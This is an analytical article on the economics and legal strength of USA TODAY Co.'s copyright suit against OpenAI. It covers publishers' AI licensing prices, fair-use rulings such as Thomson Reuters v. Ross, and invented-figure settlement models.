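| Mediahuis and Google, reported in November 2026 | €40 million, period unknown | Reported | Disputed |

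The lowest figures are mostly out of date. In January 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI was offering some publishers between $1 million and $5 million a year to train on their articles. Four months later, News Corp signed a deal with OpenAI for about ten times the top of that range. OpenAI may have raised its offers, or it may never have expected the largest publishers to accept so little.

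News Corp's deal lets OpenAI train models on new and archived articles from The Wall Street Journal, Barron's, the New York Post and other titles, and use them to answer questions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *OpenAI to start using news content from News Corp*. The deal doesn't cover books from HarperCollins, which News Corp also owns, VentureBeat reported. The companies didn't publish a price. The $250 million figure comes from the Journal, which was presumably well placed to find out because News Corp owns it.

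The price of the Meta deal also comes from the Journal. *Meta, WSJ parent sign AI content licensing deal* (Roush, 2026) cited people familiar with the deal as saying that Meta can retrieve new articles for users of its AI products and train on other material, such as story archives. TheWrap's *News Corp, Meta Strike AI Content Licensing Deal* reported that both companies confirmed the deal but not its terms.

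This makes it a little more likely that Meta also bought training rights from USA TODAY Co., whose deal with Meta three months earlier covered archives too. Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies* describes that earlier round of deals as incorporating publishers' content into Meta's language model, Llama. That sounds like training, though a journalist might describe retrieval the same way.

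The New York Times licensed Amazon content from the newspaper, its cooking app and its sports site, The Athletic, according to Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025). The Journal reported the price two months later, in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima also carried. AI training is one of the uses Amazon is paying for, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Seals $20 Million AI Deal With Amazon*. When it signed the deal, the Times was already suing OpenAI, which it says should have bought the same kind of permission.

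The Dotdash Meredith figure is the best documented. The magazine publisher, now called People Inc, belonged to a listed company whose licensing income rose by $4.1 million in one quarter, or about $16 million a year. heise online's *OpenAI pays Dotdash Meredith more than 16 million for data* explains that this is the fixed part of the price. OpenAI also pays a variable amount that depends on how ChatGPT uses the content, but that amount isn't public.

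These prices probably make the market look richer than it is. Reporters are most interested in contracts with famous publishers, which can ask for the most money. Google's British deals are confidential, as Ponsford reported, and so are most contracts with smaller companies.

### Why the prices are hard to compare

News Corp's $250 million includes both cash and credits for using OpenAI's technology (The Japan Times, 2024). If credits made up a fifth of the total, a hypothetical share, News Corp would receive $40 million a year in cash and $10 million in credits. The credits are worth as much as cash if they pay for software News Corp would have bought anyway, and less if they don't. OpenAI can provide $10 million of its own service for less than $10 million, so credits may be an inexpensive way for it to reach a high headline price.

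Other deals include benefits that are even harder to value. OpenAI paid for Axios to open four local newsrooms, in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville, according to Digiday. Axios has to spend that money on new reporters and can't keep it as profit.

How AI companies pay also matters. Neil Vogel of People Inc told investors that his OpenAI contract was "all you can eat", while Microsoft's marketplace was "a la carte". OpenAI pays People Inc regardless of how much ChatGPT uses its content, while the income from Microsoft depends on how popular Microsoft's products become. News Corp's "up to" $50 million from Meta suggests that some of that money is also conditional, though the reports don't include the conditions.

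Most of the large deals also combine archive and real-time content, with no separate published price for either. A newspaper that used the full price of News Corp's Meta deal to value its archive could badly misjudge what the archive is worth.

A price may also include a release from claims over past copying, which can change what the figure means. In Belgium, there is a dispute over what Google is paying for in its €40 million deal with Mediahuis, a European newspaper group. Cochez (2026) reports in *Mediahuis ontving via geheime deal 40 miljoen euro van Google* that an internal document described the money as compensation for copyright breaches by AI bots. Mediahuis responded that the payment covers only the use of its journalism in Google News Showcase. Cochez (2026) writes in *Mediahuis doet waarheid over deal met Google geweld aan* that this response contradicts the document.

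If the document is accurate, Google has paid a publisher for AI copying without being sued, which would be valuable evidence for USA TODAY Co. If Mediahuis's public statement is accurate, the €40 million has little to do with AI. When one company's descriptions of a payment differ this much, outsiders have reason to be cautious about every other figure in the table.

Comparing each price with the publisher's revenue roughly adjusts for the publisher's size. Amazon's payment is nearly 1% of The New York Times's 2024 revenue. The media researcher Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, calculated that OpenAI's fixed payment was also about 1% of Dotdash Meredith's revenue. News Corp took in $9.03 billion in the year to June 2026, according to AdNews' *News Corp posts record results as its pursues 'pilferers'* (2026), so its OpenAI and Meta deals together come to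 at most 1.1% of revenue. The share is nearer 2% if revenue excludes its book publishing and property websites, which the deals don't cover.

For USA TODAY Co., with revenue of about $2.2 billion, 1% would be $22 million a year, or $110 million over five years. Its demand for $250 million over the same period works out at 2.3% a year. That is a lot for one buyer, but not absurdly more than others have paid. Three publishers aren't enough to establish a going rate, and an AI company has no particular reason to base its price on a newspaper's income from print subscriptions and local adverts.

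### What Anthropic paid book authors

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion in the AI industry's largest copyright settlement so far. The settlement covers roughly 480,000 books and comes to about $3,000 a book before lawyers' fees. Authors generally share that money with their publishers.

Anthropic agreed to pay $3,000 per book to settle claims over pirated copies, although news reports often describe that sum as the price of training on a book. The company had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco held that training on the books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled while facing a trial over the pirated library, with potential damages in the tens of billions of dollars.

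Anthropic therefore paid the $3,000 mainly to avoid that trial. It had to destroy the pirated files but could keep its models. It didn't get a licence to train on the books in future. USA TODAY Co. alleges that OpenAI copied articles from newspaper websites and from Common Crawl. If a judge considered that lawful access, USA TODAY Co. would lack the kind of piracy claim that led Anthropic to pay.

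The settlement also paid for only a small share of the seven million files Anthropic had copied. Many were duplicates, and books had to meet requirements that included timely registration with the US Copyright Office. The newspapers face a similar problem with any articles they didn't register in time.

Even without these legal differences, a price per book has no obvious equivalent price per article. Courts award statutory damages per work, and at $3,000 per work, 300,000 articles would cost $900 million. A company collecting training text has more reason to count words. At $3,000, an 80,000-word book costs less than four cents a word. At that rate, a 600-word article costs about $22, and 300,000 of them cost less than $7 million.

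### What $250 million comes to per year and per article

Spreading USA TODAY Co.'s $250 million demand over five years makes it easy to compare with News Corp's OpenAI contract, which has the same total. No source suggests that USA TODAY Co. took its figure from that contract. Other periods would be just as defensible. The demand is about $36 million a year over the seven years between OpenAI's publication of its list of websites in WebText and the suit, or about $83 million a year over the three years that the law normally allows for suing.

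USA TODAY Co.'s digital other revenue, which includes AI licensing, was $75.5 million in the first nine months of 2026, or about $100 million a year at that pace. A payment of $50 million a year from OpenAI would increase that by about half. It would also be more than three times the roughly $15 million a year that the company's newer AI deals with Microsoft, Perplexity and Meta seem to add in ordinary quarters.

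The amount per article depends on how many articles OpenAI copied, and the publishers allege only "hundreds of thousands".

| Articles | Amount per article |
|---|---|
| 83,266 (the usatoday.com entries in WebText) | $3,002 |
| 200,000 | $1,250 |
| 300,000 | $833 |
| 500,000 | $500 |
| 900,000 | $278 |

The first row uses the count of WebText entries that PayAuthors took from the complaint, and the result is almost exactly the $3,000 that Anthropic agreed to pay per book. The match is probably a coincidence, because the suit also covers 18 other newspapers whose articles aren't in that count. A round number like $250 million will match something given enough comparisons, and it already matches the News Corp deal.

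Dividing $250 million by the assumed 300,000 articles gives $833 per article, or about $1.39 a word for a 600-word story. Many American newspapers pay freelancers less than that to report and write an article.

It is also well above what Amazon seems to pay. The New York Times told the court in 2023 that it publishes more than 250 original articles a day, or over 90,000 a year. Amazon's $20 million to $25 million would therefore come to at most about $275 per new article if it covered nothing else. It also covers the archive, the recipes and The Athletic, so the real figure must be lower.

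In August 2025 the Yomiuri Shimbun, one of Japan's largest newspapers, sued Perplexity in Tokyo, claiming ¥16,500 (about $112 at the time) for each of 119,467 articles that it says the company used without permission. At that rate, USA TODAY Co. would need more than 2.2 million articles to reach $250 million, and 300,000 articles would come to less than $34 million. However, the Yomiuri's claim is about retrieval, so the rate is not a price for training. It is also only the amount the newspaper is asking for.

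### Why a demand is not a valuation

A plaintiff in an American court doesn't have to prove its damages when it files a complaint. The $250 million figure also doesn't bind a jury, which may award far less or, in some cases, more. USA TODAY Co. left itself room to raise the amount by asking for "more than" $250 million.

The nine regional publishers' demand for more than $10 billion shows that such figures can be only loosely related to the value of the journalism. The lead plaintiff owns the Los Angeles Daily News and the Orange County Register, according to Gennaro's *Newspapers Seek $10B in Latest OpenAI Copyright Suit, Its 18th*. The Boston Herald, the Hartford Courant and The Virginian-Pilot are also in the suit, which Infrastructure Brief dates to 26 November 2025.

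These publishers want more than $1.1 billion each on average, while the 14 plaintiffs in the USA TODAY Co. case want about $18 million each. The newspapers and the copying are broadly similar, so the Hartford Courant can't plausibly have lost 60 times as much as the Courier Journal.

The demand is also large compared with the price of the newspapers themselves. In 2021 the investment firm Alden bought Tribune Publishing, which owned the Courant, The Virginian-Pilot and two other papers in the suit, along with the Chicago Tribune and the New York Daily News. The deal valued the whole company at about $630 million, roughly one-sixteenth of the demand.

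The $10 billion makes more sense as a total based on the law's maximum penalties, which the publishers cite, according to The Decoder. At $150,000 per work, fewer than 67,000 works would bring the total to $10 billion. In 2024, the digital outlets suing OpenAI also relied on an amount set by law, asking for at least $2,500 each time OpenAI used a story, Bauder reported. Congress set these amounts partly to deter copying, so they needn't resemble a market price.

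Damages and licence fees also pay for different things. If USA TODAY Co. won $250 million, that would cover what OpenAI had already done. OpenAI would still need permission for its next model, and the newspapers could charge for that separately. News Corp sold OpenAI permission to use its articles for five years, possibly along with a release from claims over past use. A settlement with USA TODAY Co. would probably cover both past and future use, so the total could reasonably be higher than for either alone.

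But the company also has to allow for the chance of losing. If it had a one in four chance of winning exactly $250 million (an invented probability), the claim would be worth about $62 million before legal costs and delay. The New York Times has spent more than $28 million fighting AI companies in court, according to the Associated Press. Amazon reportedly pays the newspaper less than that in a year.

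OpenAI could probably afford to pay USA TODAY Co. $833 per work, but it would have a strong reason to keep that rate private because others are suing it too. At the same rate, the 10.8 million works that PPC Land counts in the older consolidated cases would cost about $9 billion.

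## How strong is the legal threat behind the suit?

The court accepted USA TODAY Co.'s lawsuit into the consolidated OpenAI litigation and paused it on 16 October 2026, eight days after the company sued. The stay lasts until the judge decides motions in the older cases, according to *Generative AI*, a tracker of AI disputes by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. OpenAI doesn't have to answer the complaint until then, and the threat it faces depends mostly on a ruling about other publishers' articles.

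OpenAI is probably a slight favourite to win on the claims about training. The publishers have a better chance on the claims about articles that ChatGPT retrieves and repeats, but those claims are narrower and less useful to a company hoping to sell training data.

### The consolidated litigation

Judge Sidney Stein oversees the consolidated cases in Manhattan. The five sets of news plaintiffs furthest ahead are The New York Times, the eight Alden newspapers, Ziff Davis (which owns CNET and PCMag), the Center for Investigative Reporting (which publishes Mother Jones), and The Intercept. Book authors have parallel cases before him.

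In April 2025 Stein let most of the news claims he was considering go ahead. The publishers kept their main infringement claims, the claim that OpenAI and Microsoft contributed to infringement by users, and a claim that the defendants had diluted newspapers' trademarks (Southern District of New York, 2025). But Stein dismissed some of the claims about removed copyright information, and he held that a summary doesn't infringe if it shares only facts with an article.

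Novelists have done better on summaries. In October 2025 Stein refused to dismiss the authors' claim over ChatGPT's outputs, as Banner Witcoff's *Authors' Copyright Battle Against OpenAI Survives Motion to Dismiss* describes. The outputs included an outline for a sequel to George R.R. Martin's series, according to Particle News' *Judge Lets Authors' Download and Output Claims Proceed Against OpenAI*. Copyright can protect the characters and plot Martin invented, but not the facts a newspaper reports, such as a water board's vote.

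Stein also kept GPT-5 and other newer models out of the authors' case. USA TODAY Co. has attached answers from GPT-5.6, so it may have to prove facts about current models that the older cases don't cover.

On 4 September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and the five sets of news plaintiffs all asked Stein for summary judgment, which is a ruling, without a trial, on points where the important facts aren't disputed. The last briefs were due on 6 November, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). Both defendants asked for a hearing. As of early December, there was no public report of a ruling. Stein could decide for either side, or find the facts too disputed and leave fair use to a jury.

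The news plaintiffs' motion may not settle all their claims against OpenAI. PPC Land reported that they are pressing their retrieval and output claims only against Microsoft for now, because Stein has yet to decide their request for sanctions against OpenAI. In that request, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse OpenAI of misrepresenting its ability to search its training data. OpenAI has asked for a ruling on retrieval in its own motion, so Stein could still address that issue.

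The plaintiffs also want him to rule that statutory damages apply per article rather than per newspaper issue. That could matter almost as much to USA TODAY Co. as the fair use question.

Both sides also cite executives' remarks. The public briefs black out much of this material, including a remark by a Times executive that OpenAI quotes in its own favour. USA TODAY Co.'s complaint cites a Microsoft executive's description of OpenAI's conduct and the statement it attributes to Sam Altman. Such remarks probably won't decide fair use, since in 2021 the Supreme Court said it was sceptical that bad faith has any role in the analysis. If an executive had privately called the copying theft (an invented example), that wouldn't make it infringement, but it could persuade a jury that any infringement was wilful, which raises the maximum damages. An admission that chatbot answers replace visits to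 news sites would be more useful because it would be evidence of market harm.

The stay has advantages for USA TODAY Co. If The New York Times loses, the ruling won't formally bind USA TODAY Co., which wasn't a party to that case, although the same judge would presumably read the law the same way. If OpenAI loses and the judgment becomes final, a court could stop OpenAI from arguing the same point again, but courts sometimes refuse that benefit to a plaintiff that deliberately stayed out of the earlier case to see who won.

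The disadvantage is delay, and USA TODAY Co. has good reasons to want money soon. In Thomson Reuters v. Ross, an earlier AI case, 19 months passed between the trial judge's ruling and the appeal decision. If Stein ruled in April 2027 and an appeal took as long, the appeal decision would come in November 2028.

### The four factors applied to news

Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors for deciding fair use: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the original's market or value. Purpose and market effect usually matter most.

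OpenAI relies heavily on the Google Books case, which the federal appeals court for New York decided in 2015. Google had scanned millions of library books without the authors' permission so that people could search them and see snippets. The court held that this was fair use, and its decisions bind Stein.

A use is "transformative" if it serves a different purpose from the original instead of replacing it. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that newspapers write articles to engage readers, while training extracts language patterns and facts about the world to build software that writes new text.

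The publishers' best answer concerns the software's purpose. They say that OpenAI and Microsoft built commercial products to answer the questions readers used to bring to news sites, and they cite Microsoft's lead counsel, who described answering such questions as a chatbot's advantage over a list of links. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision about Andy Warhol's portrait of Prince helps them. Warhol's portrait looked quite different from the photograph it was based on, but licensing it to a magazine served much the same commercial purpose as the photograph, which counted against fair use.

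OpenAI has the stronger position on purpose if Stein considers training separately from ChatGPT's answers. The publishers need him to consider them together.

**Nature of the work.** Copyright protects published factual writing less strongly than fiction, which favours OpenAI, though this factor rarely decides a case. OpenAI's brief highlights works in the case that are mostly bare facts: sports results from July 1941, a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics and a list of Colorado snow totals. The publishers can point to columns, features and investigations, where the writing itself matters. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled against The Nation for printing a few hundred words of Gerald Ford's memoirs, which were factual but also unpublished.

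**Amount taken.** OpenAI trained on whole articles, and the publishers accuse it of copying entire archives at several stages. OpenAI replies that, under the Google Books ruling, the relevant amount is how much reaches the public.

The publishers' experts tried to get articles out of the models with more than 250 million prompts, using settings that ordinary ChatGPT users don't have. According to OpenAI, they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average less than 4.4% of each, which would be about 26 words of a 600-word story. Google won the Google Books case even though the plaintiffs' researchers recovered 16% of a book.

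**Market effect.** OpenAI's economist, Avi Goldfarb, compared individual users' browsing and found that people who started using ChatGPT didn't visit the plaintiffs' sites less. OpenAI also points out that the Times has more revenue and subscribers than before, and that two-thirds of the Times articles in the case date from before 1981. Few people are likely to cancel a subscription because a chatbot can provide information from articles that old.

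The publishers say OpenAI has the burden of proving there is no harm, including to markets that are still developing. They quote the chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, as saying that by June 2025 OpenAI was collecting 1,500 pages for every visitor it sent back, compared with 18 for Google.

USA TODAY Co. might make a better plaintiff than the Times on this factor, since its audience and revenue are shrinking. But Mike Reed has blamed changes in search, including Google's AI summaries, so the company would have to work out how much of the loss ChatGPT caused.

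USA TODAY Co. would also have to show a loss that copyright law recognises. In Google Books, the court said that a sale lost because a snippet supplied a fact generally doesn't count. If the Ohio resident skips the newspaper because ChatGPT told her the vote was 4 to 3, that loss generally wouldn't count either, because the paper doesn't own the fact.

### What other courts have decided

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within days of each other, and both sided with the AI company on the issue of training. *Publishers versus AI* (Tobitt, 2025) summarises the decisions.

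In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup called training on books "quintessentially transformative" and held that it was fair use. He treated each kind of copying as a separate use, so Anthropic won on training but not on its library of pirated books, and it later paid to settle that claim. The plaintiffs hadn't alleged that Claude reproduced their books for users, so Alsup didn't decide how the law treats a model that does. Because the case settled, no appeals court will review his ruling.

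In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against 13 authors but blamed their "half-hearted" argument about market harm. He expected that plaintiffs in such cases would often win if they brought better evidence of that harm.

The publishers' best precedent is a more recent case, Thomson Reuters v. Ross, which the federal appeals court in Philadelphia decided on 29 September 2026. It is the first American appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of points in court decisions. To build a rival search engine, the start-up Ross trained its software on some 25,000 practice questions and answers, which its contractors had written using thousands of these headnotes.

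In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the court held that Ross's use of the headnotes wasn't fair use, because Ross was aiming to compete directly and used them for "a highly similar purpose". Ross's product showed users only passages from court decisions, which nobody owns, so Ross lost over training even though its customers never saw a headnote. That ought to worry OpenAI, which relies heavily on how rarely ChatGPT repeats an article. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, agrees in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026).

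Ross has limits as a guide to this suit, however. The ruling doesn't bind courts in New York. Ross advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw and took law firms away from it, while most people who use ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet aren't using it in place of the Tennessean. Ross's software also didn't write anything, and the court stressed that this wasn't a generative AI case. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers still expect to test the ruling's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately.

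Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court got the merger doctrine wrong. Under that doctrine, copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The argument matters to newspapers because some of what they report, such as a snow total, can be worded in only a few ways.

### Market dilution

Chhabria suggested that future plaintiffs argue market dilution. Under this theory, a model may harm the market for a work without copying a sentence of it, by letting people produce huge numbers of competing works very cheaply. A romance novelist might lose sales to ten thousand machine-written romances even if none of them resembled her books. Chhabria thought news might be especially vulnerable to this competition.

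The news plaintiffs have tried to supply the evidence he found missing. They calculate from OpenAI's published prices that generating a million 500-word news-style articles would cost about $6,800, or less than a cent each. As an example, they cite Prism News, which they say runs 200 AI-generated publications with four employees.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, attacked the theory in August 2026. *Two more newsrooms are suing OpenAI. It's complicated* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes the group's warning that publishers would gain "unchecked veto power" over expression that might compete with theirs. Copyright has never let the author of a detective story sue another writer just for writing one too. If market harm from works that copy nothing protected can defeat fair use, copyright owners gain some control over whole genres and styles.

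That is a serious objection, but the dilution theory is a little narrower than it implies. Dilution matters only if someone has copied the original without permission, as OpenAI did in training. Someone who reads the Courier Journal and starts a rival website has made no copy that needs a fair-use defence.

For news, the harder problem may be causation. Cheap fake local papers could well hurt the real ones, but a model trained on everything except newspapers might write the fakes nearly as well. The publishers can answer that courts ask what would happen if everyone copied as the defendant did, so OpenAI can't defend itself by saying that each newspaper contributed very little. No appeals court has adopted the theory, and Stein would take a risk by relying on it alone.

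### The US government's filing

The US government has sided with OpenAI on training. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on 1 September, calls training "extraordinarily transformative" and Chhabria's dilution reasoning deeply flawed. The department argues that, by Chhabria's logic, Joan Didion would have owed Hemingway money whenever she published, because as a teenager she typed out his stories to learn how the sentences worked. In Kadrey, Chhabria had already rejected comparisons with human learners because one person with a model can produce competing works on a scale that no student can.

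The department also argues that compulsory licence fees would favour the largest technology companies, which can afford them, and older media companies, which own the most text.

But the filing gives OpenAI less support on the answers its models produce. It treats outputs as a separate legal question from training, and accepts that reconstructing and distributing a copyrighted work may not be transformative. It also says that a "tiny sliver" of such outputs wouldn't justify a remedy that cuts off training, which counts against USA TODAY Co.'s request to destroy models. A footnote adds that publishers can sell access to real-time and paywalled material whether or not training is fair use.

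Stein doesn't have to follow any of this. Ross pointed the Philadelphia court to the statement, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*, but still lost.

OpenAI has since published excerpts from 20 supportive court filings, including the government's. Rijo noted that the collection leaves out the filing from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supported neither side. Wikimedia thinks training was likely fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely isn't.

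### Do existing licences prove market harm?

AI companies already pay for news, and some reported contracts, such as the Times's with Amazon, cover AI training. Publishers argue that these deals make up a market, and that OpenAI damages it by taking the same kind of material for free. They lose the fee OpenAI would have paid, and the AI companies that do pay have less reason to renew.

OpenAI replies that the argument is circular. A copyright owner could in theory charge for any use, so every unpaid use, including a critic's quotation from a novel, costs the owner a fee. If a lost fee always counted as harm, the fourth factor would always favour the owner. The fee should count only if the copier needed permission, which is what the court is trying to decide.

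Alsup and Chhabria both accepted that reply. The trial judge in Ross didn't, and held that the effect on "a potential market for AI training data is enough", according to Ballard Spahr (2025). On appeal, Ross argued that there was no such market because it was the only company using headnotes for AI, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. OpenAI could hardly make that argument about news, since it buys licences itself. In the summary of its decision, the appeals court relies on competition and similar purpose, and doesn't mention licences.

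Stein has to follow the federal appeals court in New York, which has ruled both ways on whether lost licensing fees count as harm to a copyright owner. In 1994 it ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles. The publishers had set up a convenient way to pay for copies, and the court counted their lost fees as harm because the licensing market was "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". But in 2006 it allowed a book about the Grateful Dead to reproduce old concert posters in small sizes without a licence. The court found the use transformative and held that an owner can't take over a transformative market simply by offering to sell licences in it.

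The cases suggest that licences will matter most if Stein is unsure about purpose. If he finds training highly transformative, as both California judges did, he can ignore the lost fees under the poster case. He can count them under the Texaco case if he finds that ChatGPT serves much the same purpose as a newspaper.

A 2018 case falls in between and may be the publishers' strongest precedent. TVEyes recorded television news and let subscribers search it and watch clips. The court found the service somewhat transformative but ruled against TVEyes because it gave customers nearly all of Fox News's programming without paying for something of obvious commercial value. OpenAI will argue that TVEyes showed people the actual broadcasts, while a trained model rarely shows anyone an article.

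USA TODAY Co.'s own licences are probably better evidence about retrieval than about training, since none of the announcements mentions training. If the contracts cover only retrieval, OpenAI could even use them to argue that nobody pays the company for training.

A 2013 news case from Stein's own court also helps publishers on retrieval. The judge ruled for the Associated Press against Meltwater, a clipping service that scraped news sites and sent subscribers excerpts. She found that Meltwater had deprived the AP of a fee in an established market and made the AP's work less valuable by competing with companies that did pay. The decision doesn't bind Stein, but its facts are much closer to ChatGPT's search feature than those in the Google Books case.

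### Weak points of a suit filed in October 2026

The three-year limitation period is a real problem for USA TODAY Co., though perhaps not a fatal one. The company's oldest claims are in time only if it had no reason to discover the copying before 8 October 2023. The New York Times sued OpenAI on 27 December 2023. If that lawsuit first gave USA TODAY Co. reason to discover the copying, the company sued 11 weeks before the deadline. The approaching deadline may be one reason it sued when it did, though no source reports this.

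OpenAI will look for evidence that USA TODAY Co. knew sooner. It could point to its 2019 list of websites and to the training crawler it announced in August 2023. By the end of 2023, 48% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers, according to research that OpenAI cites. If USA TODAY Co. was blocking them by September 2023, it would have trouble claiming that it suspected nothing.

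Two appeal decisions from 2024 help the company. The federal appeals court in New York refused to apply a stricter test to copyright owners who are experienced at finding infringers. The Supreme Court held that an owner who sues in time can recover damages even for copying more than three years earlier. So if the discovery argument succeeds, the claims over GPT-2 and GPT-3 may be revived with full damages. Companies in talks also sometimes agree to pause the deadline for suing, and such an agreement could be private.

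USA TODAY Co. must also prove copying article by article. OpenAI says the news plaintiffs assert rights in 10.8 million works, but that the plaintiffs' own experts found only 6.3 million in the training data. For the clearest cases, the Times and the Alden papers require at least 80% of an article's overlapping three-word sequences to appear in OpenAI's copy. The two texts must also share 16 consecutive words. To run a similar test on 19 newspapers, USA TODAY Co. needs access to the training data, which it probably won't get during the stay.

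Some articles will drop out of the suit because the newspapers never registered them. Local papers also print many short factual items, which may have too little original wording for copyright to protect.

Proving that current models reproduce articles is also difficult. OpenAI's expert asked its models about 710 randomly chosen works and found no copied passages in more than 68,000 answers. But he tested the models at issue in the older cases, not GPT-5.6. Even a low rate of copying can also produce many copied passages. At the rate of 24 copied passages in 20 million conversations, a service with a hypothetical one billion conversations a day would produce about 1,200 a day.

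OpenAI's second defence for retrieval is that publishers gave implied permission by not using robots.txt to block its browsing software. It says the Times waited nearly a year before doing so. This defence looks weaker against USA TODAY Co., which said it blocked about 70 million requests from OpenAI's bots in September 2025. If USA TODAY Co. was still blocking them when GPT-5.6 gave the answers in its exhibit, OpenAI will have to explain where the text came from. One possibility is search-engine snippets, which OpenAI says made up more than 96% of the retrieval copies alleged in the older cases.

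### Which claims depend on the training ruling?

Suppose Stein rules that training on news is fair use. USA TODAY Co. would lose its largest claim, but it could continue with others.

| Claim | If training is fair use | Main difficulty in any case |
|---|---|---|
| Copying articles to train models | Fails | Limitation period, registration and proof for each article |
| Collecting articles from behind paywalls | May survive | Showing how OpenAI got each copy |
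| Retrieving articles and repeating their wording | Survives | OpenAI's separate defences for retrieval |
| Summarising articles in new words | Survives in theory | Nobody owns facts |
| Vicarious infringement | Survives only for answers | Needs a direct infringer |
| Removing bylines and notices | Probably fails | Proving intent |
| Destruction of the models | Almost certainly fails | The judge's discretion |

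The paywall claim is uncertain because the two California judges disagreed on whether to judge how a company gets its copies separately from how it uses them. Alsup considered Anthropic's pirate library separately from training, while Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by the purpose they served. The Times has especially strong evidence on this point because OpenAI obtained a collection of 1.8 million Times articles under a licence that limited it to non-commercial research. Published accounts of USA TODAY Co.'s complaint mention nothing similar, although Common Crawl's software can capture paywalled articles because it doesn't run the code that checks for a subscription.

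If training is fair use, the claim about removing bylines and notices would probably fail too, because Chhabria has held that the removal can't help or hide infringement when the copying is fair use. The claim could fail even if the publishers won on training. In 2026 New York's appeals court ruled for Shutterstock, which had stripped such information from every uploaded image, mainly to avoid viruses and protect personal data. OpenAI relies on that decision and says it only wanted clean text.

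In November 2025 another judge in Stein's court let 14 publishers go ahead with a suit against the AI company Cohere, because they had shown examples of its answers that were nearly identical to their articles. USA TODAY Co.'s exhibit about the Indianapolis Star and its other papers seems meant to support the same kind of claim, which doesn't depend on training. Winning $250 million that way would be hard, though, because even at the maximum award per work, the company would need nearly 1,700 eligible works that ChatGPT had reproduced.

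## Does suing raise what publishers are paid?

A lawsuit can bring a publisher money long before a verdict if OpenAI would rather pay than keep defending itself. In principle, suing should raise what a publisher gets for articles OpenAI has already trained on, because OpenAI otherwise has little reason to pay for them. Some plaintiffs have ended up with contracts, but nobody has shown that the lawsuits led to them. OpenAI's largest known news deal went to News Corp, which hadn't sued it.

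### Each side's alternative to a deal

A party's walk-away alternative is what it gets if negotiations fail, and the party should reject any deal worse than that. Someone with a $9,000 offer for a car shouldn't sell it to a neighbour for $8,000. A party gains leverage by improving its own alternative or by making the other side's worse.

If a publisher and OpenAI can't agree on payment for past training and the publisher doesn't sue, OpenAI pays nothing. A lawsuit changes what each side can expect without a deal. Suppose a publisher has a 30% chance of winning $250 million, and each side would spend $15 million on the case. The $250 million comes from USA TODAY Co.'s complaint, and the other numbers are invented.

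A 30% chance of $250 million is worth $75 million on average. After $15 million in legal costs, the publisher can expect $60 million from going to trial, so it should accept no less than that. OpenAI can expect to lose $75 million and spend $15 million on legal costs, so it should pay no more than $90 million. Any settlement between $60 million and $90 million leaves both better off than a trial. If the publisher's chance is only 10%, the range is $10 million to $40 million.

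Both ranges are $30 million wide because the two sides together save that much on lawyers by settling. The model doesn't predict where in the range they will settle. That depends on factors such as who needs money sooner and who bargains better.

The threat to sue also has to be believable. At these costs, a publisher with less than a 6% chance of winning would lose money on average by suing, so OpenAI could ignore the threat. A small newspaper with a $5 million claim couldn't cover $15 million in costs even if it were certain to win.

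This calculation assumes that both sides agree on the odds, that the publisher wins either the full $250 million or nothing, and that neither side minds risk. It also assumes that each side pays its own lawyers, although American courts can make the loser of a copyright case pay the winner's fees. The settlement covers only past copying, so permission to use future articles would cost extra.

### What changes the range

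Relaxing some of these assumptions can shift the range substantially or eliminate it. The figures below are again invented, except for the 8.9% interest rate, which is roughly what USA TODAY Co. pays on its main loan.

| Situation | Publisher's minimum | OpenAI's maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of winning | $60 million | $90 million |
| 10% chance of winning | $10 million | $40 million |
| 30% chance, but any award is three years away, discounted at 8.9% a year | $43 million | $73 million |
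| 30% chance, plus a 2% risk of an order that would cost OpenAI $5 billion | $60 million | $190 million |
| 30% chance, but settling would cost OpenAI $50 million in payments to other publishers | $60 million | $40 million (no deal) |
| Publisher believes it has a 50% chance, OpenAI believes 10% | $110 million | $40 million (no deal) |

**Delay** makes an award worth less today, which lowers both the publisher's minimum and OpenAI's maximum. The table uses the same discount rate for both sides, but a publisher with expensive debt may discount future money more heavily than OpenAI does. Its minimum would then fall further than OpenAI's maximum, and OpenAI could offer less.

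An order to destroy models could cost OpenAI far more than any damages award to one publisher, so even a small risk of such an order greatly increases what OpenAI should be willing to pay. In the table, the lowest payment the publisher should accept stays the same because the publisher gains no money when OpenAI deletes a model. That minimum would rise if the publisher could win such an order and then charge OpenAI for agreeing to leave the models running.

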